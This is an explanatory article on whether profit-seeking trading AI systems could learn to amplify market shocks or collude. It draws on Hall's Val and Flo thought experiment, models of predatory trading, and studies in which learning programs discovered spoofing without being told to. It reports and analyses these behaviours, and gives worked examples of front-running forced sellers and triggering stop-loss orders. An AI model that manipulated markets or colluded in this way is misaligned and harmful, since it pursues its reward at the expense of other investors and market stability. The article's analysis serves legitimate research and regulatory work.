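# Trading AI systems that learn to amplify market shocks or collude for profit

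## What is the worry about trading AI systems?

Trading AI systems are computer programs that choose and place orders in financial markets. They learn their methods from data or from trial and error, whereas older programs followed rules that a programmer wrote. Central bankers and financial economists worry that a program whose only goal is profit could learn to amplify market shocks or to collude, leaving other people in the market worse off, even though nobody designed it to do either.

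One worry is shock amplification, which is trading that makes a price move more than outside news or forced selling alone would. Suppose a pension fund must sell a large block of government bonds within the week, and a trading system detects the selling on the first morning. The system sells the same bonds ahead of the fund, pushing the price lower than the fund's sales alone would have, and then buys them back near the bottom.

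The other worry is tacit collusion, in which rivals compete less in order to earn more, without any agreement or communication. Suppose two trading systems both have good evidence that a share is worth more than its price. If each buys less than it would when competing, the price rises less and both earn more.

Human traders also have incentives to collude or amplify market shocks, and regulators already police market abuse. A learning system adds a difficulty because the firm's managers may never have asked for the behaviour and may not recognise it when it appears.

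### How orders move prices

Traders buy and sell by sending orders to a market. An order either trades immediately at the best available price or waits to trade at a price the trader has set. A market maker is a trader who stands ready to both buy and sell, sets the prices at which others trade, and earns the small gap between its buying and selling prices. Market makers supply much of a market's liquidity, which is how much people can trade quickly without moving the price much.

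A market maker does not know who is on the other side of a trade. Many orders come from noise traders, who buy or sell for reasons unrelated to the asset's value: a saver needs cash for a house, or a fund has new contributions to invest. Others come from informed traders, who know something about the asset's value that the price does not yet reflect, and a market maker who sells to them loses money. The orders look the same, so market makers protect themselves by raising the price when purchases outrun sales and lowering it when sales outrun purchases. Price impact is how far an order moves the price against the trader who places it. In the simplest models the relation is a straight line:

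new price = old price + λ × (purchases − sales)

The Greek letter lambda stands for a number that is small in a liquid market and large in an illiquid one.

Price impact is how private knowledge gets into public prices, since informed buying pushes an underpriced asset up towards its value. It also makes moving a price expensive. A trader who sells heavily gets worse prices as the price falls, then pushes the price back up when buying back. If price impact is proportional to trade size, this round trip earns nothing even before fees, so amplifying a shock can be profitable only if other people's trades cover the cost.

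### Competing and holding back

Suppose two traders know that a share trading at £100 is really worth £112. Every 1,000 shares they buy in total raises the price by £1, and for simplicity both pay the final price. Each would like to buy many shares, but every purchase raises the price they both pay.

| Outcome | Shares each trader buys | Final price | Profit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash level | 4,000 | £108 | £16,000 |
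| Cartel level | 3,000 | £106 | £18,000 |
| One trader deviates from the cartel level | 4,500 against 3,000 | £107.50 | £20,250 against £13,500 |

The Nash level, named after the mathematician John Nash, is the outcome in which no trader can gain by changing only its own action. In this example, if one trader buys 4,000 shares, the other can do no better than to buy 4,000 too. Economists use the Nash level as the competitive benchmark and call any profit above it supra-competitive. The cartel level is the outcome that maximises the traders' joint profit. Here it earns the pair an extra £4,000 at the expense of the people who sold to them, and it leaves the price £6 below the share's value, compared with £4 below under competition.

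Two traders who meet only once will not stay at the cartel level, because each can add £2,250 to its profit by buying 4,500. Repeated meetings can make staying there more profitable. Suppose each trader buys 3,000 for as long as the other does, and goes back to 4,000 for good after any deviation. Deviating now gains a trader £2,250 once and costs it £2,000 in every later round. Let γ (gamma) be the value of a pound in the next round relative to a pound today. Holding back is more profitable whenever γ is above 9/17, or about 0.53, which is true for any reasonably patient trader. The threatened return to 4,000 is an example of enforcement, also called punishment, which is a response by a rival that makes deviating unprofitable.

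The arithmetic proves only that cooperation can last. Buying 4,000 in every round is also a stable outcome of the repeated game, and the theory does not predict which outcome two learning programs will reach. Real traders also seldom see a rival's orders. They see the price, and a price of £107.50 may mean that the rival deviated or that noise traders happened to be buying.

### How a program learns to trade

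*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) defines AI-powered trading as algorithmic trading combined with reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and comes to prefer those that earned more reward. For a trading system, the reward is usually profit, perhaps with a deduction for risk. The system ends up with a policy, which is a rule that links each situation to an action. To find a good policy, the system has to explore by sometimes choosing an action that does not look best, in case its estimate is wrong.

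A trader who plans ahead wants, in each situation, the order that maximises profit now plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. Q-learning is a simple way of approaching that answer by trial and error. The program keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of the long-run value of each action a in each situation s. After every trade it revises the estimate for the action that it took:

new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′)]

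Here r is the reward the trade earned, s′ is the situation that followed, and max Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action available there. The discount factor γ has the same role as in the example of the two traders. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far one experience shifts the estimate. Suppose the old estimate was 50, the trade earned 20, the best action in the new situation has an estimated value of 60, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The action's value based on the latest trade is 20 + 0.9 × 60 = 74, so the estimate moves a tenth of the way from 50 to 74, which is 52.4.

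The program needs no description of how the market works, which is why Dou and colleagues call such algorithms model-free. Its learning rule has no term for rival traders, who affect it only through the rewards it collects and the situations it encounters. But if the situation includes the last price, the program can learn to respond to an unusually high price with aggressive buying, and such a policy can enforce collusion even though nobody programmed it. Learning is also harder when several programs learn in the same market. A lone Q-learner in an unchanging environment will find the best policy if it explores enough, but that guarantee no longer holds when the other traders are also revising their policies.

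Developers often train a system by self-play, which means having it compete against copies of itself. The method suits games such as Go, where losing a practice game does no harm and the rules never change. In a simulated market, it lets a firm train the system without risking real money. But the copies share habits, and training may not test those habits against traders who behave differently.

An LLM agent is a system built on a large language model that takes actions such as setting prices or placing orders. Unlike a Q-learner, which starts with no knowledge and learns its policy from thousands of rewards, an LLM agent has already been trained on an enormous amount of text, some of it about markets and cartels. Its owner gives it a goal in ordinary words, so it can trade immediately without any training on profit. Its conduct may therefore depend on the wording of its instructions or on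 ideas from its training text.

### Val and Flo

In his speech *Monsters in the deep?* (May 2024), Jonathan Hall used a thought experiment combining markets, learning and games to ask whether neural networks could become "deep trading agents", which choose and carry out trading strategies by themselves. Hall is an external member of the Financial Policy Committee, the Bank of England body that watches for risks to the stability of the UK financial system, but he was giving a personal view. A neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of adjustable connections. Training sets their strength, and with many layers people find the result very hard to interpret.

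Hall divided traders into two styles and imagined a network for each, while admitting that the distinction is less clear in practice. Value traders look for assets priced above or below their fair value, and their trading tends to move prices back toward it. Flow-analysis traders study who will have to buy or sell next, and why. They will sell an asset that is already cheap if they expect more selling, which pushes the price further below fair value.

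"Val", the value-trading network, trains on past price changes and all the readable data about economic fundamentals until it is in effect a simulation of the market. Its managers add risk measures and loss limits, then refine it by asking people to choose between pairs of possible responses, which gives the network a reward function nobody can read. If Val outperforms human traders, capital moves to it and the humans leave. Hall had seen this happen in trading on American employment figures, which people used to do by hand but can no longer do fast enough to compete.

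Prices in such a market become more accurate but also more brittle. Hall illustrated this with an image classifier that correctly recognised a panda, then confidently labelled it a gibbon after researchers altered the picture too slightly for a human to notice. A tiny change in market prices might similarly flip a trading signal from "buy" to "strong sell", and a supervisor would struggle to tell an error from a real discovery. Crowding makes this worse because, as more money follows one strategy, returns shrink and firms borrow more to keep their profits up. Hall compared this with Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with Nobel laureates among its founders, which nearly collapsed after the Asian and Russian crises of 1997 and 1998 before the Federal Reserve coordinated a rescue.

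The flow-analysis network, called "Flo", produces both behaviours in the opening examples. High-frequency traders, whose computers trade in fractions of a second, already use simpler programs to do part of its work. They try to predict other people's orders by reading the list of waiting orders, sending small orders to see what happens, and detecting when a large institution is buying so they can buy too. Flo would go further by using reinforcement learning in a market full of other systems that are also learning.

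Hall argued that collusion arises because the most profitable policy in a repeated game is often to cooperate until another player's action triggers a change. He cited simulations by Dou and colleagues as support. He placed this risk in a wider class of interactions between learning systems, in which the systems may alter what their rivals learn or develop signals that people cannot interpret.

Hall argued that a sudden shift in supply and demand hurts Val, whose forecasts stop working, but that Flo can learn to profit from it. He asked why Flo would not then act to make such shifts larger or more likely. At the extreme, Flo would learn that unstable markets offer the best returns. This tendency might appear only during a shock, when it would do the most damage.

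The argument depends heavily on the step from profiting from instability to producing it, which Hall supported with a question and no model. For the conclusion to hold, Flo must gain more from the instability than it loses to the price impact of its own orders. Flo must also encounter enough crises in training, real or simulated, to learn that they are profitable, and severe crises are rare in the historical record. Both conditions may be achievable, but the goal of making a profit doesn't guarantee either.

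The two networks go wrong for different reasons. Val fails at the task its owners set when a small disturbance throws it off. Flo succeeds at its task, but the task itself is flawed. Traders pursue returns, while the public wants a stable and efficient market, and a network that is good enough at earning returns may sacrifice stability and efficiency. This is a case of the alignment problem, the difficulty of giving an AI system goals that match what people really want. According to the Academy of Social Sciences' *Exploring the impact of AI in the financial sector*, Hall has since called financial markets an obvious testing ground for work on that problem, partly because finance already has settled rules for human conduct.

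Hall said explicitly that he was describing possible future systems, not anything he saw in the market at the time. He cited a survey by the Dutch regulator AFM, which found that firms trading with their own money widely used machine learning, but mainly simple statistical methods applied to recent prices and orders. He believed that firms used deep learning to look for trading signals and then put those signals into more traditional and predictable programs.

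### When many systems react alike

A market can amplify a shock even if no trader gains from it. Suppose a hundred funds must each sell once their losses reach a limit. Bad news lowers the price by 1%, a few funds reach their limits and sell, the price falls again, and more funds reach theirs. If every 1% fall causes enough selling to lower the price by another 0.5%, the total fall is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, which adds up to 2%. If every 1% fall causes another 0.8%, the total is 5%. The more alike the funds are, the more of them sell at the same time, and the larger the further drop that each fall causes.

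This passive amplification differs from Flo's in who benefits. A fund that has reached its loss limit would do better without the other sellers, since it could sell at a higher price. The system in the bond example would lose money without them, because its profit depends on them pushing the price down. Amplification is "deliberate" in this sense when a policy's profit depends on the larger price move, even if the program has no awareness.

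Passive amplification can also happen without AI. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, describes hedge funds that borrow heavily to trade government bonds, using similar strategies in several countries. Market contacts told the Bank that these funds contributed to a rise in French government bond yields when they reduced their borrowing, although the spillover to other markets was limited.

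Hall's intuition was that AI would strengthen the passive kind. Once firms agree on the best way to build a trading model, and the models can absorb all the available data, nobody has much financial reason to fund a different approach. Human traders differ partly because each can take in only a fraction of that data, and their differences help a market absorb surprises. Hall also allowed that networks with different training data, settings and time horizons might keep a market as varied as it is now, and that new models could add diversity at first and reduce it later.

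Other officials have focused mostly on this passive risk. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank forum in June 2026 that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same prompts or triggers, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. She added that the danger grows if their objectives drift from the original ones, which is closer to Hall's concern about Flo. The Bank of England is working with the Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, an institution that serves central banks, on simulations to find which features of an agent's design produce herding. In Project Logos, one of its projects with the Bank for International Settlements, AI agents act as portfolio managers in a simulated market, according to Business Quarter's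 *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

### The argument since 2024

Hall returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in "Principals and Agents", which the Bank of England's *Speeches* page lists as a talk at the CFM-Imperial Workshop on Quantitative Finance. In economics, a principal delegates a task to an agent, who carries it out. *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (Jakubowski, 2026) summarised Hall's warning that autonomous AI trading agents could collude, amplify market volatility and threaten liquidity provision. The first two are Flo's behaviours from the 2024 speech. That speech gave liquidity less attention, mentioning it mainly as something that collusion had reduced in a simulation. Jakubowski's summary gives it equal weight, which is justified because the same forced sale moves the price further when market makers withdraw.

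By the time of the second speech, the Financial Policy Committee had taken up the most striking claim from what began as one official's thought experiment. A press report archived by News Sniffer, *Bank of England says AI software could create market crisis for profit*, quotes the committee's view that "models might learn that stress events increase their opportunity to make profit" and act to make such events more likely. The committee also said models could facilitate collusion. *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that reinforcement-learning traders in a simulated market find ways to collude, and even to manipulate prices for their own profit, which can reduce liquidity.

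Evidence on the systems firms actually run is more reassuring, at least for now. In June 2026 Breeden said investors were using AI largely for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought autonomous agents could spread quickly, according to The Business Times' *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns*. A survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, published in October found that 86% of the 196 responding firms used AI, according to The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). Of the 105 that answered the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Business Quarter adds that 46% had agents that could act within set restrictions, 22% had agents with conditional autonomy and only 2% had agents with broad autonomy.

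Those figures cover all kinds of financial business and tasks, so they don't measure how many agents place orders in markets. In November, the committee judged that the use of agents in systemically important functions remained limited. But the Bank of England observed the same month that recent incidents had illustrated how hard it is to control individual agents and the dynamics among several of them.

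## When does making a price shock worse pay?

Making a price shock worse can pay when other people must sell whatever the price, or when a falling price makes them sell. An old argument, usually credited to Milton Friedman, holds that speculators who push prices away from their proper level lose money, because they can do so only by selling when prices are low and buying when they are high. This argument works for a trader whose orders nobody else reacts to. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues challenged it in a 1987 working paper.

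### Why pushing a price usually earns nothing

Suppose a share trades at $100, and its price falls by $1 for every 100,000 shares sold and rises by $1 for every 100,000 bought. A trader shorts 100,000 shares, which means borrowing and selling them while planning to buy them back later. The price falls steadily from $100 to $99 during the sale, so the trader receives an average of $99.50 per share. Buying the shares back raises the price from $99 to $100, so the trader also pays an average of $99.50 per share and makes no profit.

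Huberman and Stanzl (2004), in *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage*, worked out when this holds in general by studying round trips, which are sequences of purchases and sales that add up to zero. Their trader has no special knowledge of the asset's value but knows exactly how orders move its price. They proved that if price impact is permanent and stays the same over time, the trader can make unlimited profits unless the relation between order size and price change is a straight line. A straight-line relation also rules out profitable round trips, provided that orders fill no better than halfway through the price move they cause, as in the example above.

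If the relationship between trade size and price change isn't a straight line, a trader could profit just by buying shares and selling them again. Suppose buying 100,000 shares still raises the price by $1, but selling 100,000 lowers it by only 80 cents. A trader who buys ten blocks of 100,000 raises the price from $100 to $110 and pays $105 a share on average. Selling the ten blocks lowers the price to $102 and brings in $106 a share on average, for a profit of $1 million. Trading twenty blocks instead of ten would earn $4 million.

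A similar trick works if large orders have less permanent impact per share than small ones: the trader buys in small pieces and sells in one block. In real markets, the impact of a large order grows roughly with the square root of its size, but this pattern doesn't necessarily make the trick profitable. Mastromatteo and Bouchaud (2014) built a model that reproduces the pattern and proved that the model rules out price manipulation. This is compatible with Huberman and Stanzl's result, which requires only the permanent part of the impact to grow in a straight line with order size, not the temporary part that disappears after the trade.

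Changes in liquidity create another exception, which matters during a crisis. Suppose trading 100,000 shares moves the price by $2 in a panic but by only $1 an hour later. A trader who shorts 100,000 shares in the panic pushes the price from $100 to $98 and sells at an average of $99. If the price is still $98 when liquidity recovers, the trader can buy the shares back at an average of $98.50 and make $50,000. The trade fails if the price rebounds first.

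Huberman and Stanzl also assume that everyone else's orders are random, average out to zero and do not depend on what the trader does. Amplifying a shock can pay when that assumption is false.

### What a forced seller changes

Now suppose a fund must sell 300,000 of the $100 shares today. If no one else trades, the sale lowers the price to $97 and the fund receives an average of $98.50 a share. But a trader who learns of the sale in advance first shorts 100,000 shares at an average of $99.50, which lowers the price to $99. The fund's selling then lowers it to $96. The trader buys back the shares at an average of $96.50, which raises the price to $97, and makes $3 a share, or $300,000.

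The trader's profit comes entirely from the fund, whose average sale price falls from $98.50 to $97.50. The fund receives $1 less on each of 300,000 shares, which adds up to the $300,000 the trader earned.

The trader can earn more if the lower price makes other investors sell. Suppose other investors have placed stop-loss orders, which trigger a sale once the price falls to a set level, on 100,000 shares at $96.50. The fund's sales alone would not trigger these orders, but the fund's sales and the trader's short sale together push the price past $96.50. The stop-loss sales then push it down to $95 after the fund has finished selling. The trader buys back at an average of $95.50 and earns $400,000. The price ends at $96 instead of $97 because investors who would otherwise have kept their shares have sold them.

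| What happens | Lowest price | Final price | Trader's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund sells and the trader does nothing | $97 | $97 | None |
| The trader shorts and buys back, with no fund selling | $99 | $100 | $0 |
| The trader shorts before the fund sells | $96 | $97 | $300,000 |
| The trader shorts before the fund sells, with stop-loss orders at $96.50 | $95 | $96 | $400,000 |

A short formula covers every case in which the trader acts:

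trader's profit = λ × Q × F

Here λ is the price change per share traded, Q is the number of shares the trader shorts, and F is the number of shares others sell, minus the number they buy, before the trader buys back. The trader's own price impact cancels out because it lowers the average selling price and the average buying price by the same amount. If impact is constant, linear and permanent, Hall's Flo would therefore have no such cost to cover over a round trip, and any net selling by others in between would make the trade profitable before fees.

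Under this formula, such a trader also earns more from the same trade in a crisis, because when liquidity halves, λ doubles and so does the profit.

A trader may not need a forced seller. If the stop-loss orders are the only other orders in the market, the trader can trigger them alone by shorting 350,000 shares, which lowers the price from $100 to $96.50. Those orders lower it further to $95.50, and the trader buys back the shares for a profit of $350,000. The trader has then started the shock as well as amplified it. But this trade takes three and a half times as many shares and requires knowing where the stop-loss orders are.

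### Predatory trading

Predatory trading means selling alongside a trader who is forced to sell, then buying back at the lower price. *Predatory Trading* (Brunnermeier and Pedersen, 2005) models this among large traders, such as hedge funds, whose orders move the price. They trade with long-term investors, such as pension funds, who buy more as the price falls but do not try to predict future prices. The asset is cheap relative to its expected value, so every large trader wants to own as much as possible, but each faces limits on how much it can hold and how fast it can trade. At some point, some large traders run into financial trouble and must sell everything, and all the large traders learn which ones are in trouble.

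In the simplest example, two large traders each hold 8 shares and can hold at most 10. The price starts at 116 and moves by 1 for every share traded. When one trader has to sell, the second sells at the same speed, and together they push the price down to 100. The second trader then buys 10 shares, and the price recovers to 110. If the second trader had kept its 8 shares until the forced sale was over, the price would have fallen only to 108.

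The predator sells its 8 shares for 108 each on average and buys 8 back for 104 each, a gain of 32. The distressed trader would have received 112 a share without the predator and gets 108 with it, a loss of 32. Brunnermeier and Pedersen show that this gain and loss are always equal when there is a single predator. Long-term investors as a group lose nothing, since they sell shares back to the predator at the prices they paid.

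The predator keeps selling even when the price is below 110, the level it will return to. The last share sells for 101 on average and costs 100.50 to replace, so selling it adds 0.50 to the profit. Hall's flow-analysis trader, who sells an asset that is already cheap, does the same. The profit comes from the distressed trader's price impact, which is how Brunnermeier and Pedersen distinguish predatory trading from ordinary price manipulation.

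Predators can also create the distress they exploit. In an extended version of the model, a trader must sell everything if its wealth falls below a threshold. Brunnermeier and Pedersen describe six traders, one of whom has to sell after a loss from outside the market. Three others can survive if everyone expects only that one failure, because the predators then sell briefly before buying. If everyone expects four failures, the predators sell for longer, the price falls further and all four fail. Either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

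### Speculators who start a trend

A positive-feedback trader buys after prices rise and sells after they fall. Some expect the trend to continue, while others have to sell when prices drop because of a stop-loss order or a lender's demand for more collateral. These traders don't have to sell at the outset, but a price move can trigger the orders that a speculator needs to profit.

The classic model comes from *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1990). Besides positive-feedback traders, it has passive investors, who buy when an asset looks cheap and sell when it looks expensive, and rational speculators, who hear news early. The speculators trade first. In the next period everyone learns the news, and the positive-feedback traders buy if the price has just risen and sell if it has just fallen. Finally the asset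 pays out what it is worth.

Suppose a share is worth $100 and good news will add $4. Without speculators, the price stays at $100 until the news is public and then rises to $104, which is correct. The positive-feedback traders have had no earlier rise to follow. Speculators who know the news will buy at once, and they also know that their buying will attract positive-feedback traders. Suppose every $1 of early rise leads to enough buying to add 50 cents to the next price. If the speculators are certain of the news, they compete to buy until the price today equals the price they expect next:

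early rise = $4 + 0.5 × early rise

The solution is $8. The price rises to $108 and later falls back to $104, so the speculators have doubled the move that the news justified. With bad news of the same size, the price would fall to $92 and then recover to $96. The positive-feedback traders lose money by buying at $108 or selling at $92.

No speculator in this model is big enough to move the price alone. Each buys ahead of demand that it expects, and the amplification results from many of them doing so. Informed speculation can therefore destabilise a market without manipulation, but this result depends on the order of events. *Is Rational Speculation in the Presence of Positive Feedback Traders Destabilizing* (2023) adds more trading dates and another piece of early information to the model. Prices can then overreact, underreact or even move in the wrong direction, and speculation can be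 either stabilising or destabilising. De Long and colleagues proved that rational speculators can amplify price moves, but not that they normally do.

A single large trader can exploit feedback more deliberately, especially when other investors follow published rules. *Dynamic Arbitrage from Price-Based Risk Constraints* (Nicolai and Risteska, 2025) studies funds that must cut their holdings when recent price swings grow. A trader can move the price sharply and quickly reverse most of the move, which raises measured volatility without leaving the trader with a large position. The funds' rules then require them to sell, and the trader profits by buying from them at a favourable price.

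Their central point is that a market can pass Huberman and Stanzl's test and still offer profitable round trips once funds follow rules like these, which base tomorrow's orders on today's prices. In one example, an order's price impact disappears before the next trade. Selling 100,000 shares and buying them back is then profitable only if the first sale causes the funds to sell more than 200,000. If the impact were permanent, any extra selling by the funds would make the round trip profitable, so whether amplification is profitable depends heavily on how quickly prices recover.

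Nicolai and Risteska estimated how large such funds can become before the opportunity appears. When the funds' combined holdings of a single asset equalled an average day's trading in it, the market failed their test in 66.8% of the simulated conditions. Their cautious estimate of a safe size was about a sixth of a day's trading. Calm markets were the most vulnerable, because a small jolt raises measured volatility by a larger percentage when volatility is low. These figures come from a model with assumed levels of price impact and don't show that anyone has carried out such an attack.

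### What limits the profit

According to the formula, a trader who knows that others must sell should short as many shares as possible, but in practice the trader has limited capital, and the price may rise before it falls. If unexpected good news takes the $100 share to $103 before the fund begins to sell, the trader who shorted at $99.50 has a paper loss of $350,000. A firm that allows losses of only $250,000 would already have closed the position, buying 100,000 shares in a rising market. Brunnermeier and Pedersen note that when traders cannot see one another's losses, a trader who sets out to exploit others' forced sales may end up being exploited instead.

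Even a trader with ample capital has to know that the selling is coming. If no selling follows the short sale, the trader loses only fees. If other investors buy 300,000 shares instead, the trader loses $300,000. A trader who thinks selling and buying are equally likely has no expected profit, however large the possible gain.

This is why large funds are secretive. Brunnermeier and Pedersen point out that hedge funds spread their business across several brokers and banks so that none sees the whole position. In their model, predators who know the size of a troubled trader's position wait longer before they begin to buy. Traders who expect others to discover the size of their position when they get into trouble therefore choose a smaller one from the start.

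Rivals who buy early also limit the trader's profit. In the $100 example, if they buy 200,000 shares before the trader buys back, net selling by others falls from 300,000 shares to 100,000 and the trader's profit falls from $300,000 to $100,000. Competition among predators has a similar effect. Brunnermeier and Pedersen compared markets with the same total holdings and one third of the traders in distress. The price fell about 3.3 below its eventual level with two predators, 0.8 with six and less than 0.3 with eighteen. Each predator wants to buy before the others do, and their buying supports the price while the forced sale continues. The distressed traders still receive less than they would from a secret sale, because the predators' early selling brings the price down faster.

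Predation disappears if the surviving traders have enough unused capital. With three traders and one in distress, the other two start buying immediately if each holds less than half of its maximum position. A fund in trouble would then benefit from announcing its sale. But Brunnermeier and Pedersen found that traders who choose their positions in advance do not keep that much capital in reserve. Idle capital earns nothing in normal times, so it is worth holding only if crises sometimes offer bargains, and some risk of predation therefore remains.

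In De Long and colleagues' model, more speculators can mean more volatility, because they compete to buy before the positive-feedback traders do and so create the rise that those traders follow. Competition among predators has a calming effect instead, because rivals support the price by buying before the forced sale ends.

Where rivalry among predators protects a distressed seller, collusion would remove that protection. If predators agreed to keep selling until the forced sale was over, they could act like a single predator, pushing the price down further and making a larger joint profit. Tacit collusion cannot arise in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model because its traders cannot see what the others are doing. Brunnermeier and Pedersen add that it might arise if traders could observe or infer one another's trades, since the group could then punish anyone who started buying early.

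## Could a trading system learn to amplify shocks without being told to?

A profit-seeking program could learn to amplify shocks, but only if its training shows that doing so is profitable. The trader in the $100 example already knew how orders move prices and who would have to sell, whereas a learning program has to work this out from its rewards. That requires a particular sequence of experiences, which many common training methods do not provide.

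### What the program has to experience

First, the program's training has to include the effects of its own orders. Developers often train trading programs on recorded prices, which do not react to a new order. Suppose the record includes the day the fund sold 300,000 shares and the price fell from $100 to $97. In the replay, the program can short 100,000 shares at $100 and buy them back at $97, for a profit of $300,000. According to the earlier profit formula, it would earn the same in the live market.

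A program trained on recorded prices can therefore learn to sell ahead of forced sellers. When it does this in a live market, its selling pushes the price down to $96 instead of $97, although nothing in its training showed this extra $1 drop.

The program cannot learn to cause selling from recorded prices. In a live market with stop-loss orders at $96.50, its short sale would help trigger those orders and earn another $100,000. The replay still shows a profit of $300,000, because the recorded price stopped at $97. The program can discover the extra profit only in a market that responds to its trades.

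The program also has to try a short sale large enough to trigger those stop-loss orders. Without the fund's help, that takes 350,000 shares, and selling fewer earns nothing. A program that experiments with 10,000 or 50,000 shares loses a little in fees each time and gets no hint that a much larger sale would be profitable.

Positive-feedback traders are easier to discover because small trades that exploit them are profitable, which can lead a program to try larger ones. Suppose every $1 rise attracts enough buying to add another 50 cents. A program that buys 10,000 shares raises the price by 10 cents, its followers add 5 cents, and it sells for a profit of $500 before fees. If it buys 100,000 shares instead, it earns $50,000.

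Finally, the program has to connect the later profit with the first order. Suppose a Q-learner counts profit only when it closes a position. In each crisis it pays $5,000 in fees to short 100,000 shares, waits while the fund sells, and then makes $300,000 by buying them back. All its estimates start at zero, the learning rate α is 0.1 and, for simplicity, the discount factor γ is 1.

| Crises in which it has made the trade | Estimated value of shorting | Estimated value of waiting | Estimated value of buying back |
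|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$500 | $0 | $30,000 |
| 2 | −$950 | $3,000 | $57,000 |
| 3 | −$1,055 | $8,400 | $81,300 |
| 4 | −$610 | $15,690 | $103,170 |
| 5 | $520 | $24,438 | $122,853 |

The profit moves back one step at a time, so it does not affect the estimate for the short sale until the third crisis, and that estimate stays negative until the fifth. Staying out of the market has an estimated value of zero, so a program that always chose the action with the highest estimate would stop making the trade after the first crisis, even though it had just made $295,000.

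The program would return to shorting the shares only through random exploration. If it picks a random action 5% of the time and has ten actions to choose from, it will short the shares in about one crisis out of 200. Five attempts would take about 1,000 crises, more than market history contains, though a simulator could supply them. Goldstein notes that developers generally reduce exploration as a program's predictions become more reliable, so a program that first encounters a severe crisis after a long calm period may have almost stopped experimenting.

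Developers can speed this up by passing rewards back over several steps at once or by reusing stored experiences. They can also reward the program for its paper profit after every step, but measuring profit this way could by itself teach the program to push prices. For example, if the program shorts 100,000 shares at an average of $99.50, pushing the last price down to $99, it shows a paper profit of $50,000 before anyone else has traded. Buying the shares back wipes out that profit, but if γ is 0.9, the program counts the later loss as only $45,000. Pushing the price then seems to be worth $5,000, even though the round trip earns nothing.

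### Which kinds of training allow this

| Way of training | Does the market react to the program's orders? | Are there enough shocks? | Can it try a large first order? | Can it connect the order with the later profit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded prices | No | Only those in the record | Yes, but the price does not move | Only profit from selling that happened anyway |
| Responsive simulator | Yes, in the way its designer assumed | As many as the designer includes | Yes, at no real cost | Yes, with enough repetition or planning |
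| Self-play | Yes | Only if some simulated traders have to sell | Yes, at no real cost | Yes, but rivals keep changing |
| Live trading | Yes | Rarely | Only within the firm's limits, with real money | With difficulty, because other news also moves the price |
| LLM agent with no training on profit | Only once it starts trading | It does not need them to learn the idea | If its instructions and limits allow it | It may already know the connection from text |

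A program is most likely to discover shock amplification in a responsive simulator, which is also where the designer has the most control over whether it does. Pushing the price will be profitable if the simulated investors follow price moves and prices recover slowly, but not if prices recover before anyone follows. Real investors may also react differently from the simulated ones.

In live trading, other people's reactions are real, but a firm would have to let the program place large, seemingly pointless orders during a crisis, when risk managers are least likely to allow experiments. It is more plausible that the program would learn the strategy in a simulator and then adjust it using the results of its live trades.

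When a program trains against copies of itself (self-play) and every copy has to cut its position after a certain loss, one copy can profit by pushing the others over their limits. Without forced selling or other simulated traders that follow the price, the program has nothing to exploit, however long it trains.

### Programs that learned to spoof

Researchers first looked for learned manipulation in a simpler strategy called spoofing, which means placing orders intending to cancel them before they trade. To buy at a lower price, a program might place large sell orders just above the current price. Other traders see the orders, expect the price to fall and sell to the program for less. The program then cancels its sell orders.

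Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2016) modelled spoofing as a reinforcement-learning problem to find out what makes it attractive to a trader. They built the manipulation into the model, so their work is better evidence of when spoofing is profitable than of whether a program would discover it unaided.

Takanobu Mizuta tested this in 2020 with a genetic algorithm, which tries many strategies, keeps the most profitable and varies them to produce the next batch. The algorithm learned in a simulated market that reacted to its orders. It settled on market manipulation as the best strategy, although Mizuta had not built it to manipulate the market.

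David Byrd's *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022) added a possible remedy. Byrd first put a handwritten spoofing program into a simulated market and trained another program to recognise what it did. He then replaced the spoofer with a reinforcement learner that maximised profit, and it discovered spoofing on its own. When he used the recogniser to change the learner's rewards, the learner avoided spoofing and still made money, though less than it could have by spoofing. The remedy needs examples of the behaviour to avoid, which a firm will not have for a strategy that nobody has seen before.

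Mizuta and Byrd showed that a program can learn to manipulate markets when its designer asks only for profit. But spoofing is much easier to learn than shock amplification. Other traders react to a spoof order almost at once, so the reward comes quickly, and the program can train on ordinary days without waiting for a crisis.

### Speculators that plan ahead

The strongest evidence on shock amplification itself comes from the economists whose collusion simulations Hall cited. *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, 2026) summarises their study of a market with a handful of informed speculators, each large enough to affect the price. The other traders include positive-feedback investors and arbitrageurs, who trade against wrong prices but have limited means to correct them.

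After good news, the speculators can make money together by buying aggressively, which pushes the price above the asset's value and attracts the positive-feedback investors. They then sell together while the price is still high. After bad news they can do the reverse, selling to push the price below the asset's value and buying back later. Dou calls this a negative bubble, and it is the case most relevant to worries about market crashes.

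These speculators begin by trading aggressively, unlike the two colluding traders in the earlier example, who held back. Dou identifies two obstacles that make the speculators' plan harder to sustain than ordinary collusion.

One obstacle is the speculators' growing incentive to sell early. Suppose two speculators each hold 100,000 shares when the price reaches $108, and every 100,000 shares sold still lowers the price by $1. If they sell together, the price falls to $106 and each receives an average of $107 per share. If one sells first, that speculator averages $107.50 and the other $106.50, so going first is worth an extra $50,000. If each holds 200,000 shares, going first is worth an extra $200,000. Once the bubble is large, neither speculator has an incentive to keep to the plan that suited both at the start.

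The other obstacle is that a speculator may decide not to do its share of the buying at the start, and the others can do little to punish it if the bubble never grows large.

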